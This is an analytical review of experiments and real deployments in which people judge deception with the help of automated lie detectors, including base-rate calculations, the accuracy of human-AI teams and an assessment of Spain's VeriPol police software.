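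The calculation also assumes that people who would have bought the verdict follow it just as closely when they get it without asking. If they followed only 60% of imposed "lie" verdicts, perhaps because they had not paid for them, the remaining judges would have accused about 31% of the writers whom the detector labelled liars, well above their usual 20%. Each judge saw only one statement, so the data cannot show whether a few people always follow the detector or many people follow it occasionally.

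If people who do not ask for advice ignore it, imposed and optional advice should produce the same results. Accusation rates were almost equal in the two conditions, but judges were right 56.5% of the time with imposed advice and 50.8% with optional advice. Von Schenk and colleagues take this as a sign that people's reluctance to use the detector limited its benefits. That interpretation is inconsistent with the claim that people ignore advice they did not ask for, because imposing advice can improve on offering it only if it influences some people who would not have asked for it. The difference of 5.7 points could be due to chance, in which case imposing the advice had no clear benefit over offering it.

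In a direct test, researchers would ask every judge whether she wants the verdict and then show it to a random half of those who declined. If these judges accused as often after a "lie" verdict as after a "truth" verdict, they would be ignoring the verdict.

### Why some judges asked and then followed

Judges who bought the detector's verdict accused more people mainly because of the verdict, though there is limited evidence that they were also more suspicious to begin with. Judges who asked for the verdict accused 58% of the writers when they received it and 28.0% when they did not. Judges who did not ask accused 20.8%. The difference between 28.0% and 20.8% was not statistically significant (p = 0.07), and von Schenk and colleagues conclude that people who want the detector are not inherently more prone to accuse. That conclusion is too strong, because the data are also compatible with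 a difference of up to about 15 points.

A different kind of self-selection probably explains why buyers followed the advice so closely. People who have no idea whether a statement is true have the most reason to ask for help and the least reason to overrule it. If the mixture calculation is right, this self-selection would account for the whole difference between imposed and requested advice, and the act of asking would have no effect of its own. Offering a detector to a group of moderators might then lead to about as many accusations as requiring all of them to use it.

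The fee complicates the comparison between judges who bought the verdict and those who received it unasked, because buyers may have followed it partly to avoid wasting their money. Von Schenk and colleagues suggest that a free detector might attract more users but influence them less. They tested only one price, so their results do not show how price affects demand.

The fee also makes the low demand harder to interpret. With a bonus of 50 pence for a correct answer, a verdict costing five pence pays off only if it raises the chance of being right by more than ten percentage points. A judge who expected to be right half the time would benefit from a detector with 67% accuracy, but one who expected to be right 60% of the time would not. Bhattacharya and colleagues also point out that the researchers did not tell judges how accurate the detector was. Von Schenk and colleagues attribute the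 low uptake to algorithm aversion, a general reluctance to use algorithms, but some of it may have been caution about buying a product of unknown quality. Buyers were 9.3 percentage points more accurate than judges who asked for a verdict but did not receive one, a gain worth slightly less than the fee.

After the task, judges answered questions about the detector. Judges were more likely to have asked for its verdict if they thought it was better than the average person, thought it was better than themselves, or thought it made few false accusations. A one-standard-deviation increase in each belief was associated with a change of three to six percentage points in the chance of asking. The effects are modest, and judges who had just bought a verdict may have rated the detector highly to justify the purchase.

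Judges' estimates of the detector's overall accuracy did not predict whether they asked for its assessment. Von Schenk and colleagues explain this by a positive correlation between those estimates and judges' ratings of the detector relative to themselves, and say that people who considered the detector accurate also thought they could outperform it. They seem to have misread the correlation. On the scale as they describe it, higher values mean that the detector is better than the judge, so the correlation suggests that people who considered the detector accurate were less likely to think they could outperform it.

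Judges may also ask for the detector's verdict so that they can blame it for an accusation. A manager who tells an applicant that the software flagged his answers may feel less responsible than one who says she does not believe him. Von Schenk and colleagues consider this plausible, but they did not measure responsibility directly, and their evidence mostly counts against it. Judges who said they would feel guilty about a false accusation were no more likely to ask for the verdict. Those who bought it also seem to have been about as willing to change their minds when the detector cleared a writer as when it flagged one, though clearing someone requires no excuse. A better test would vary whether the accused person learns that a machine was involved. If judges want to shift blame, they should follow the detector's accusations more often when the accused will learn of them.

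### Judges who reject accusations

Loconte and colleagues concluded that people incorrectly reject a machine's accusations, whereas this experiment became known for showing that machines make people accuse more. The two claims are compatible because the first compares judges with the detector and the second compares them with judges who had no detector. With imposed advice, judges accused 30% of the writers, far fewer than the detector did (64%) but more than judges with no detector (19%). A judge who gives partial weight to a detector that accuses often will reject many of its accusations and still accuse more people than she would have without it.

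The weight judges give a detector's output varies widely between experiments. Judges in Kleinberg and Verschuere's experiment agreed with the detector no more often than chance would predict. In this experiment, the accusation rate was higher after a "lie" verdict than after a "truth" verdict, by 27 percentage points when the verdict was imposed and by 79 points when judges had bought it. If judges had always copied the detector, the difference would have been 100 points. The format may explain part of the contrast between the experiments, since Kleinberg and Verschuere's judges could reverse an uncertain score by moving a slider slightly, while these judges had to contradict a plain verdict.

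Accusations cost the writer money, so judges had a reason to reject them even if they trusted the detector. Suppose a judge knows that "lie" verdicts are right 63% of the time and has no opinion of her own. She has a 63% chance of the bonus if she accuses the writer and a 37% chance if she believes the writer. Accusing earns her an extra 13 pence on average but costs the writer £2. If she values a pound of the writer's money at more than seven pence of her own, she will choose to believe the writer. Her choice would look like distrust of the detector, when she was only unwilling to take £2 from somebody on such weak evidence.

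However, earlier experiments found that judges with no detector and no stated cost to the speaker are also biased towards belief, so concern for the writer can be only part of the explanation. The researchers could have measured how much this concern mattered by removing the £2 penalty for some judges, or by applying it only to writers who had lied.

People also give machine advice too little weight in tasks that don't involve accusing anyone. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that radiologists underweighted an AI system's predictions, and that access to the predictions did not improve their performance on average. The radiologists also treated the predictions as independent of their own information, although a doctor and a program examining the same image rely partly on the same evidence. Some of the apparent reluctance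 to accuse may therefore reflect a general tendency to underweight advice.

None of the deception experiments described so far compared a machine's accusation with an identical one from a person, so they cannot show whether judges resist accusations from machines in particular. A recent experiment outside deception detection did make such a comparison.

### Harsh marks from a machine

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested whether 1,339 teachers in Greece would correct a wrong grade. Each teacher saw a student's exercise with a grade of five out of ten, supposedly from either a colleague or an AI system. A list showed which of the student's five answers were correct. Half of the teachers saw work that deserved eight points, so the grade was too harsh, while the rest saw work that deserved two, so it was too lenient. The teachers then gave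 their own grade, and the researchers measured how far it was from the correct one.

When the grade was too harsh, teachers who thought it came from a colleague ended up about 1.4 points from the correct grade on average, compared with about 1.6 points for those who thought it came from an AI system. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimate that the AI label increased this distance by 0.3 points, or 22%. The unadjusted difference is closer to 14%. For lenient grades, the average distance was 1.9 points with the human label and 1.8 with the AI label, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

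The result contradicts the idea that people are especially reluctant to accept harsh judgments from machines. If anything, the AI label made teachers slightly less willing to overturn a harsh grade. Under either label, teachers corrected about half of the three-point error when the grade was too low and less when it was too high. This comparison is rough because the student's work differed between the harsh and lenient versions, but it is consistent with judges leaning towards leniency and a machine making them slightly harsher.

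The reason for the effect is unclear. Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers left a harsh grade in place because it made the AI system look competent. In their mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through another variable, perceived ability accounted for 73% of the effect and perceived responsibility for 47%. These shares total more than 100% because the researchers analysed each perception separately and the perceptions overlap. The teachers rated the system after choosing a grade, so some may have rated it as able because they had just agreed with it.

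The teachers' ratings do not fit this explanation well either. They rated the AI system's ability below the human colleague's even when the grade was harsh, although the gap was smaller than for lenient grades. Dolan (2026) reports in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes* that co-author Rigissa Megalokonomou was most surprised by the contrast between what teachers said about AI and what they did. In her view, distrust did not make them more vigilant. Surveys about attitudes to AI may therefore poorly predict how carefully people will check a detector's accusations.

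The effect of the AI label on harsh grades was largest among humanities teachers and also clear among teachers under 51, those with a postgraduate degree and those who felt confident with technology. Goulas and colleagues advise caution about these comparisons because the estimates for some groups overlap. If the comparisons hold up, choosing people who are confident with technology to supervise a detector would not be enough to prevent over-reliance.

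A low grade is a much milder judgment than an accusation of lying. The teachers could also work out the correct grade from the list, while someone reading a stranger's weekend plans has almost nothing to check. The teachers' ability to check makes it more worrying that they left so much of the error in place, but it also means that the 22% figure cannot be applied to lie detection. Researchers could adapt the design by showing judges the same accusation, labeled as coming from either a human or a machine, and telling them that both sources are equally accurate.

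### Flags when few statements are lies

The judges knew that half of the weekend plans were lies. In everyday use, lies would usually be much less common, so most of a detector's flags can be wrong, as they were for the moderator when one review in ten was fake.

The share of flags that are correct follows from Bayes' rule. Let *b* be the base rate, *h* the hit rate and *f* the false-positive rate. Then

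share of flags that are correct = *bh* / (*bh* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

This detector flags 81% of lies and 47% of true statements, so 63% of its flags are correct when half of the statements are lies. If one in ten is a lie, 1,000 statements contain 100 lies and 900 truths. The detector flags 81 of the lies and 424 of the truths, so 16% of its flags are correct. If one in a hundred is a lie, less than 2% of its flags are correct.

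The next table shows the same calculation for judges who read 1,000 statements, 100 of them lies, if they accuse liars and honest writers at the same rates as in the experiment.

| | Lies caught | Truths called lies | Share of accusations that are correct |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No detector | 16 | 205 | 7% |
| Imposed advice | 37 | 215 | 15% |
| Optional advice | 33 | 279 | 10% |
| Detector alone | 81 | 424 | 16% |

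Judges who knew that lies were rare would probably accuse fewer people, so the numbers of false accusations are likely too high. But the detector's verdict doesn't indicate how common lies are. A judge who follows "lie" verdicts because she has learned that they are right about two times in three will trust them far too much if she moves to a setting where most people are honest.

The detector would have to be far better to be useful at this base rate. If it still caught 81% of lies, its false-positive rate would have to fall from 47% to 9% for half of its flags to be correct, and to 1% for nine in ten to be correct. Raising the threshold would lower the false-positive rate, but the detector would then miss more lies.

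The problem is an old one in lie detection. According to *The politics of deceptive borders* (2019), the US National Research Council concluded in 2003 that the polygraph would not be useful for screening large groups with few offenders, even if it worked as well as its vendors claimed. *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance* (2025) makes a similar argument about software that screens air passengers and flags some for staff to inspect by hand. According to the paper, it is doubtful that this system could cope with a false-positive rate above 10%. The detector of weekend plans has a false-positive rate nearly five times as high.

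A person who reviews the flags can reduce the harm only if she has evidence that the detector lacks. If she has only the statement, her own impression will hardly help her find the 81 liars among the 505 people flagged. An employer who can check an applicant's references is in a better position because she can investigate a flag before accusing anyone. Judges in the experiment did not have this option and had to call the statement true or false at once.

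Widespread use of detectors could also change the base rate of lying. Von Schenk and colleagues mention that easier accusations might discourage lying but might also spread distrust, and they note that a short online experiment cannot measure such long-term effects. If detectors did deter lying, there would be fewer lies to catch, and a larger share of flags would fall on honest people. An organisation that introduced a detector when lies were common would therefore have to keep checking what share of its flags were correct.

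## Whether a weak judge can improve a stronger machine: calculation and pooled studies

In the 2019 hotel experiment and the 2020 overruling experiment, no group of judges with advice was as accurate as the detector that advised them. The calculation below shows why it is so hard for a weak judge to match a detector. It uses a judge who is right 54% of the time, the average in Bond and DePaulo's meta-analysis, and a detector that is right 67% of the time, like the one for weekend plans.

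### One judge and one detector

Assume that half of the statements are lies and that the judge and the detector are each as accurate on lies as on truths. Both answer only "lie" or "truth". Their errors are independent, so the detector does no better or worse on the statements that the judge gets wrong. For 1,000 statements, the expected numbers are:

| | Detector right | Detector wrong |
|---|---:|---:|
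| Judge right | 362 | 178 |
| Judge wrong | 308 | 152 |

The judge has to choose only on the 486 statements where she and the detector disagree. The detector is right on 308 of these, but nothing distinguishes them from the other 178, so her best policy is to side with the detector every time. She is then right on 362 + 308 = 670 statements, the same number as the detector alone. If she sides with it in a random half of the disagreements, she is right on 362 + 243 = 605 statements, or 60.5%.

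More generally, let *h* be the judge's accuracy, *m* the detector's, and *r* the share of disagreements in which she adopts its verdict, regardless of whether it is right. Then

accuracy = *h* + *r*(*m* − *h*).

Her accuracy rises from 54% to 67% as *r* goes from 0 to 1, and no value of *r* takes it higher.

The odds give the same result. When the detector calls a statement a lie, the odds that it is one are 67 to 33, or about 2.0 to 1. If the judge disagrees, dividing these odds by 54/46 leaves 1.7 to 1, so "lie" is still the better answer. It would take five independent judges, all disagreeing with the detector, to justify overruling it. Consulting five judges on every statement would raise accuracy only from 67.0% to 67.1%, because they would rarely be unanimous and would often be wrong when they were.

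To beat the detector, a judge must reject its wrong verdicts more often than its correct ones. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, give a formula for this case. Let *H* be the share of correct verdicts that the judge adopts when they contradict her own, and *F* the share of wrong ones. Then

accuracy = *hm* + *h*(1 − *m*)(1 − *F*) + (1 − *h*)*mH*.

In the example, the judge beats the detector only if, among its verdicts that contradict her own, she rejects wrong ones more than 1.73 times as often as correct ones (308 divided by 178). If she rejects 20% of the correct ones, she must reject at least 35% of the wrong ones. If she rejected all the wrong ones and none of the correct ones, her accuracy would be 84.8%, because she and the detector both get the remaining 152 statements wrong.

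People seem to fall well short of that ratio. Across ten datasets, most of them not about deception, Berger and colleagues found that people rejected advice that contradicted them 80% of the time when it was wrong and 66% of the time when it was correct, a ratio of 1.2. A judge who did the same in the example would be right 60.9% of the time, hardly better than if she had settled each disagreement by tossing a coin.

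### Confidence, evidence and known weaknesses

A judge can pass the limit if she knows something that distinguishes one disagreement from another. She may have evidence that the detector lacks, like the reader who knows that the Underground does not go to Stansted. Suppose that she has such evidence for one statement in ten and is right about 90% of these, while she guesses on the rest. Her overall accuracy is still 0.1 × 0.90 + 0.9 × 0.50 = 54%. But if she overrules the detector only where she has this evidence, and the detector is equally accurate everywhere, the pair reaches

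0.1 × 0.90 + 0.9 × 0.67 = 69.3%.

The gain is small and easy to lose. If she also feels sure about some statements when she is only guessing, she loses 1.7 points for every additional tenth of the statements where she replaces the detector's verdict with her own. Two such tenths would leave her below the detector. She therefore needs to be right more often when she feels sure, and the people who judged videos in earlier experiments were overconfident.

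She could also know where the detector fails. Suppose it is right on 40% of statements about an unfamiliar topic, which make up a tenth of all statements, and on 70% of the rest. Its overall accuracy is again 67%. If a judge with 54% accuracy took over the unfamiliar topic, overall accuracy would rise to 68.4%. This requires somebody to have tested the detector on each topic separately, and an operator with those results might retrain it instead.

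Combining human and machine judgments can give less accurate results than either alone, even when both report reliable confidence scores. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) considers several agents, human or machine, that choose between two answers and are calibrated, so that an agent is right on 80% of the cases to which it assigns 80% confidence. It proves that a rule for combining their answers can guarantee at least the accuracy of the least accurate agent only if it follows the same agent in practically every case. The rule can make an exception when another agent is completely certain.

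Each agent's confidence reflects only its own accuracy, so a judge cannot tell from her confidence alone whether to defer to the detector. Suppose she is 90% confident in her judgment of each of 100 statements and is right about 90 of them, which justifies her confidence. If the detector is right about 67 of the same statements, she should overrule it when they disagree. If the statements are easy and the detector is right about 95, she should defer to it.

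The theorem concerns guarantees that hold however the agents' errors overlap, so it does not rule out a combination that works well in a particular setting. A website that later learns the truth about some reviews could record whether the moderator or the detector was right in each kind of disagreement and base its rules on those records. Without them, a moderator who overrules the detector whenever she feels sure risks making decisions less accurate.

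### Pooled results from 106 experiments

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) examined how often real human-AI teams outperform the better of the two working alone. They screened 5,126 papers and kept 74 that measured the performance of people alone, an AI system alone and both together. These papers, published between January 2020 and June 2023, contained 106 experiments and 370 effect sizes. MIT Sloan (2024) called this the first large-scale meta-analysis of the question.

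The table gives the main results as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

| Comparison | Effect (*g*) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| Together against people alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Together against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| – decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
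| – creation tasks | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| – AI better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| – people better alone | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |

AI systems thus helped people, but on average the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. The estimated gain over people alone may be somewhat too high, because Vaccaro and colleagues found signs that researchers publish such gains more readily. They found no such sign for the estimated loss relative to the better of the two.

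Judging whether a statement is a lie is a decision task, where participants choose from fixed options or give a number. Combining people with AI worked significantly better in creation tasks, such as writing a text or making an image, than in decision tasks. However, only 34 of the 370 effects came from creation tasks, and the average gain in those tasks could be due to chance. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work contains routine parts that people can leave to the AI. In most of the decision tasks, the person and the machine each made the whole decision.

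The average loss partly reflects which tasks researchers studied. The AI system alone did better than people alone in 249 of the 370 comparisons, and people did better in the other 121. If the studies had included more tasks at which people do better, the average might have been a gain. For lie detection from text, where detectors usually do better than people, the loss of 0.54 is more relevant than the average.

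The meta-analysis covers experiments on deception, including the 2020 study of tutorials on fake hotel reviews and an experiment by Ángel Alexander Cabrera, Adam Perer and Jason Hong, who used the same design for several tasks and kept the AI system's accuracy at 73%. Lai and Tan's 2019 experiment appeared before the period it covers, and the experiments on accusations and on *Golden Balls* appeared after.

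Cabrera and colleagues' results show how much the judge's own skill matters:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Bird images | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the machine. The formula for team accuracy supports this. Assuming independent errors, it implies that people settled about 86% of their disagreements with the machine correctly on bird images, but only 60% on hotel reviews, where always siding with the machine would have settled 69% correctly. People can often see that a photograph is mislabelled, but they usually can't tell from reading a hotel review that its label is wrong.

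Showing an explanation or the machine's confidence made no significant difference to these results. Vaccaro and colleagues conclude that researchers may want to focus less on both and more on how people and machines divide the work. But they recorded only whether participants saw a confidence score, not whether the score was informative, so their finding does not show that a well-calibrated score is useless.

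Only three of the experiments divided the work between people and machines in advance. In one, an AI system classified images and estimated how confident a person would be about each. It kept the images on which its own confidence was higher and passed the rest to people. The combination was right 84% of the time, compared with 67% for people alone and 75% for the AI system alone. A detector could divide statements in the same way, but this would help little unless people were clearly better than the detector at judging some of them. In Kleinberg and Verschuere's experiment, judges did no better than the detector even on the statements for which its confidence was lowest.

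The effects also varied greatly between experiments, and differences in task and skill explain only some of the variation. Teams did better in more recent papers, with an average effect of −0.56 for 2020 and 0.11 for the first half of 2023, though the second figure could be due to chance. The AI systems in these experiments are now at least three years old. Better systems may give better advice, but they also raise the standard the team has to beat.

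### A second person as tiebreaker

The judges in these experiments had to decide when to trust the machine. In *The hybrid confirmation tree*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) study a procedure that removes this decision. A person and a machine judge the same case independently, and if they agree, their verdict stands. If they disagree, a second person judges the case without seeing the machine's verdict, and that person's answer is final.

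This is a majority vote between two people and a machine, except that the second person works only when necessary. If all errors are independent and both people have accuracy *h*, the accuracy of the tree is

*hm* + *h*(1 − *m*)*h* + (1 − *h*)*mh* = *h*² + 2*h*(1 − *h*)*m*.

The first term on the left covers cases where the first person and the machine are both right. The other two cover cases where only one of them is right and the tiebreaker agrees with that one. If each person is right 54% of the time and the machine 67%, the sum is 0.362 + 0.096 + 0.166, or 62.4%.

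The tree would therefore beat a person alone by 8.4 points and a judge who follows the detector in half of their disagreements by 1.9. It would also beat a majority vote of three people, who would reach only 56.0%. It would need a tiebreaker for 49% of statements, or about 1.5 people per statement on average, compared with 2.5 for a three-person vote that stops when the first two agree. But the detector alone would be 4.6 points better than the tree and would need no human judges.

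The tree falls short because two judges who agree always outvote the machine, as the right-hand side of the formula shows. When two judges with 54% accuracy agree, they are right 0.54² / (0.54² + 0.46²) = 58% of the time, so letting them overrule a detector that is right 67% of the time lowers accuracy. The tree can beat the detector only if the detector's accuracy is below 58% or the judges' accuracy is above 59%.

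Berger and colleagues reach the same conclusion for other accuracies. The tree beats both the machine and a human majority only when the machine is slightly more accurate than an individual person and both are better than chance. This range of accuracies disappears if people make much the same mistakes as the machine and each other. If people's mistakes are similar to each other's but not to the machine's, the tree can beat a human majority even when the machine is a little less accurate than a person.

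In lie detection, people's errors probably overlap, since most judges tend to believe people and may fall for the same convincing liar. In the extreme case, the second person would always give the same verdict as the first, so every tiebreak would confirm the first person's answer. The tree would be right 54% of the time, and the machine would contribute nothing.

In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger and colleagues compare the tree with ordinary advice, using ten existing datasets on medical diagnosis, deepfakes, criminal rearrest, news headlines and online reviews. The datasets contain about 41,800 judgments by 1,229 people. They took the answers of people who had worked without advice, formed every possible pair and calculated what the tree would have decided. The tree was more accurate than people with advice in all ten datasets, by 4.45 percentage points overall (95% interval 3.73 to 5.27),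 although the difference was negligible for beer reviews.

Tiebreakers had an advantage because they had no earlier answer to defend. When the machine was right and contradicted the first person, tiebreakers agreed with the machine in 71% of cases, whereas people who received advice changed their own answer in only 34%. The tree did worse when the machine was wrong, because tiebreakers rejected the machine's verdict in only 47% of disagreements, compared with 80% for people who received advice. The tree did better overall because the machine was right 77% of the time, so it would be a poor choice for a detector that is often wrong.

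The comparison favours the tree in one respect, because the tree used up to 1.5 people per case and advice used only one. The reanalysis also could not test how a tiebreaker behaves when she knows that a colleague and a machine have disagreed. She might read more carefully, or try to guess which of them gave which answer.

Lai and Tan's reviews are the dataset on deception, with accuracy of 51% for people and 87% for the machine. The tree was 6.65 points more accurate than people who saw only the machine's label, which puts it at about 68.5%. The formula predicts 69.6%. But it was 6 points less accurate than people who saw the label with the accuracy statement, and 4 points less accurate than those who saw it with shaded words, two of the few conditions in which advice beat the tree. Berger and colleagues attribute this to the tiebreakers, who were almost guessing.

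In this dataset, the tree needed a tiebreaker for 49% of the reviews and was still about 18 points less accurate than the detector alone. A judge who can hardly tell lies from truths can improve simply by following a good detector more often. The tree makes more sense in fields such as dermatology, where the tiebreaker can be an expert.

### Learning to correct a machine's confidence

A judge who works with one detector for months might learn when to trust it. *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026) tested whether people can correct for an AI system that is overconfident or underconfident. In each of 50 consecutive trials, the 200 participants watched moving coloured dots for one second, then saw which colour the system had picked as having the most dots and how confident it was. They judged whether the system was right and immediately received feedback. The colours had equal numbers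 of dots, so the confidence score was the only useful information.

The system was right half the time in all four conditions. In the overconfident version, the score was typically about 88% when the answer was right and 50% when it was wrong, so participants did best if they believed only answers with a score above about 75%. In the reversed version, high confidence meant that the answer was probably wrong. Participants' accuracy improved in every condition:

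| Confidence score | Trials 1–10 | Trials 41–50 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

Li and Steyvers describe the learning with a model in which a person converts the stated confidence *c* into a perceived chance *v* that the answer is right:

log(*v* / (1 − *v*)) = *b* + *w* log(*c* / (1 − *c*)).

Here *b* is general trust in the system and *w* is sensitivity to its confidence. After each answer, both change in proportion to the difference between the outcome (1 if the system was right, 0 if it was wrong) and *v*. In the overconfident condition, *b* fell from 0.62 to −1.9. For an answer with a stated confidence of 50%, the logarithm on the right is zero, so this drop lowered the perceived chance that the answer was right from 65% to 13%.

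Reversed confidence was much harder to learn. In the last 20 trials, 44% of participants in that condition were still at or below 60% accuracy, compared with fewer than 15% in the other conditions. They had stopped relying on the score but had not learned to invert it. People can apparently adjust to a detector whose confidence scores are exaggerated, but many would struggle with one whose scores are highest when it is wrong, as might happen on unfamiliar material.

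The experiment offered much better conditions for learning than lie detection does. Someone who used the confidence score perfectly could have been right 97% of the time, and no detector of written lies separates its correct verdicts from its wrong ones nearly as well. Participants also had no impressions of their own to mislead them. Most importantly, they learned the truth after every trial. A moderator who deletes a review rarely finds out whether it was genuine, and Li and Steyvers expect learning to be harder when feedback is late or missing.

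An organisation could provide some of this feedback by including cases whose truth it already knows. Feedback did not teach viewers of *Golden Balls* to spot lies, and it may not teach judges to do so either, but it might still teach them when to trust the detector.

### Accuracy and answerability

Some decisions require a person to answer for the verdict, so they cannot be left to the detector. Berger and colleagues note that a human expert can be held legally and ethically accountable, unlike an algorithm, and that the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight in high-stakes uses. Vaccaro and colleagues accept that where law, ethics or safety rule out full automation, a fair test is whether the person does better with the machine than alone. Advice that raises a judge's accuracy from 54% to 60.5% passes that test.

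The requirement still adds errors. In the example, the advised judge makes 65 more errors per 1,000 statements than the detector would, and the tree makes 46 more. An organisation can decide that accountability is worth the extra errors, but it should know how many there are. It should also consider what the judge can answer for. If she copies every label, she matches the detector's accuracy, but her only reason for an accusation is that the software labelled the statement deceptive. In the tree, a judge who agrees with the detector has reached the verdict on her own and can explain it, though her reasons are not much better than a guess.

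Accuracy is also a poor measure when one kind of error is worse than the other. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend measures that account for how much harm each error does, and they note that people may be worth including if they prevent rare but very harmful mistakes. The next table applies this idea to 500 lies and 500 truths. It assumes that judges label 47% of lies and 39% of truths as lies, as in Bond and DePaulo's meta-analysis, that the detector is the one for weekend plans, and that all errors are independent.

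| Who decides | Lies caught | Truths called lies | Accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Judge alone | 235 | 195 | 54.0% |
| Detector alone | 404 | 235 | 66.9% |
| Confirmation tree | 312 | 188 | 62.4% |
| Accusation only if judge and detector agree | 190 | 92 | 59.8% |

Compared with a judge alone, the tree would catch 77 more lies and accuse slightly fewer honest people. Requiring the judge and detector to agree before accusing anyone would avoid 143 of the detector's 235 false accusations but miss 214 more lies. This looks worse on accuracy, but it is the better policy if a false accusation is at least 1.5 times as bad as a missed lie. In that case, even a weak judge improves on the detector, because her agreement adds some evidence.

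The benefit has a narrow range. When judge and detector both call a statement a lie, the odds that they are right are only about two to one (190 to 92). If a false accusation is more than about twice as bad as a missed lie, accusing nobody on this evidence would be better, even if a person is willing to take responsibility for the verdict.

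## Lie-detection and fraud-detection software in use

From 2018 to October 2024, Spain's National Police could check robbery reports with a detector called VeriPol. Pretending to be the victim of a crime is a crime in Spain, so if VeriPol wrongly flagged a report as false, a robbery victim could become a suspect.

### VeriPol's training and claimed accuracy

Quijano-Sánchez, Liberatore and colleagues built VeriPol with the police, as they describe in *Applying automatic text-based detection of deceptive language to police reports* (2018). They used 1,122 robbery reports from 2015, of which 588 were false and 534 true. An officer with long experience of interrogation spent two years classifying reports and left out many that he was unsure about.

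The program turned each report into counts of words and parts of speech. The researchers then used a regression method called LASSO to choose among these features. It looks for the weights that minimise

prediction error + λ(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|),

where a larger λ makes large weights more costly, so that many weights become exactly zero and their features drop out. A logistic regression on the remaining features gave the probability that a report was false.

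Mentions of insurance, expensive phones, motorcycle helmets and attacks from behind raised the estimated probability that a robbery report was false, as did negations such as "could not see". Mentions of buses, number plates, neighbours, doctors and the robber's appearance lowered it. The details that raised the probability fit a person who invents a theft to claim insurance, but they also fit an honest victim who was robbed from behind by somebody in a helmet and cannot describe the robber's face.

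Quijano-Sánchez and colleagues trained the model on all reports but one, tested it on that one, and repeated this for every report. Accuracy was 91.5%, with an AUC of 0.97. VeriPol flagged 545 of the 588 false reports (93%) and 52 of the 534 true ones (10%). Two police officers experienced in such cases also judged 659 of the reports from the text alone:

| | Accuracy | False reports called false | True reports called false |
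|---|---:|---:|---:|
| First officer | 76.0% | 85.6% | 37.1% |
| Second officer | 72.6% | 96.8% | 61.2% |
| VeriPol | 92.7% | 95.6% | 11.2% |

The officers did not show the truth bias that most judges show in experiments. About 58% of these reports were false, but the first officer called about 65% of them false and the second about 82%. A detector that makes ordinary readers more suspicious might therefore make officers like these less suspicious, provided they accept its verdict when it classifies a report as true.

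VeriPol's accuracy is far above the 74% average for text detectors in Loconte and colleagues' meta-analysis, but the test was probably too easy. The researchers left out uncertain reports, which removed many of the cases in which an officer would most need advice. They may also have chosen the features using reports that they later used for testing. Their model settings suggest one fixed set of about 160 features, although they do not explicitly say that they chose the features only once. If they did, each test report had already influenced the model that classified it. The same procedure reached 97.5% on Ott and colleagues' positive hotel reviews, compared with 89.8% for the original detector.

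A further problem is that police officers write the reports that VeriPol scores. *Tres sistemas de policía predictiva en España* (Martínez Garay, 2025) points out that an officer's doubts about a complainant may affect the wording of the report. VeriPol could then return that suspicion to the police as a seemingly independent score. The study is the Spanish edition of *Three predictive policing approaches in Spain* (Martínez Garay, Boix Palop and colleagues, 2024), the most detailed outside assessment, which a human rights organisation commissioned.

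In AlgorithmWatch's *Spanish police plan to extend use of its lie-detector*, an officer says that they never transcribe a complainant's account word for word. Part of the VeriPol training taught officers to write in a way the software could process. The two officers may have picked up their colleagues' doubts from the wording, which could also explain why they did so much better than the usual 54%.

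### The pilot in Murcia and Málaga

In June 2017, the researchers tried VeriPol for one week in four police departments in the Murcia area and for another week in six around Málaga. They ran it on all new robbery reports and on all robbery cases from 2017 that were still open. Officers then questioned complainants whose reports scored high, and closed a case as false only if the complainant confessed.

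According to the paper's results table, officers closed 31 false cases in Murcia and 49 in Málaga during the pilot, compared with 3.3 and 12.1 in an average June from 2008 to 2016. The paper's text gives 25 and 39 for the pilot. The reported success rate for Málaga, 84.78% of the complainants questioned, matches 39 confessions from 46 people, but 49 confessions would not produce that rate with any whole number of people.

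Even with the higher numbers, the comparison is weak evidence of how much VeriPol contributed. The 80 cases are about as many as these areas would normally close in five months, and the officers were working through a backlog of about five months. They had not already closed the cases in this backlog, so the pilot probably uncovered false reports that would have gone unnoticed. But *Applications of Data Science in Policing* (Liberatore, Quijano-Sánchez and Camacho-Collados) reports that two visiting experts in detecting false reports installed the software, trained the local officers and supervised the work. Their visit might have led to many confessions even without VeriPol.

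All 21 officers and officials who answered a survey after the pilot thought VeriPol could be useful, and 18 gave the highest rating when asked whether they would use it regularly.

The developers took the overall success rate of 83.54% as a minimum for the share of VeriPol's flags that were correct, because some liars may not have confessed. Different accuracy figures circulated soon after the pilot. Cardiff University's *Scientists develop lie detector test for written text* (2018) gave "over 80 per cent", which seems to come from the pilot. The police announced more than 90%, apparently from the test on the 2015 reports. Martínez Garay cites an April 2019 press report in which a police chief put the accuracy at 96%.

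### What a confession proves

A confession is better evidence than an officer's impression, but the pilot's success rate is not simply a measure of VeriPol's accuracy. Let *p* be the share of questioned complainants who lied, *c* the share of liars who confess, and *e* the share of honest people who falsely confess. Then

success rate = *pc* + (1 − *p*)*e*.

If no honest person confesses, *e* is zero and the success rate cannot exceed *p*, as the developers assumed. If every liar and one honest person in ten confessed, a success rate of 83.5% would mean that 82% of those questioned had lied. False confessions would therefore have to be common to change the result much, although each one would be a serious injustice.

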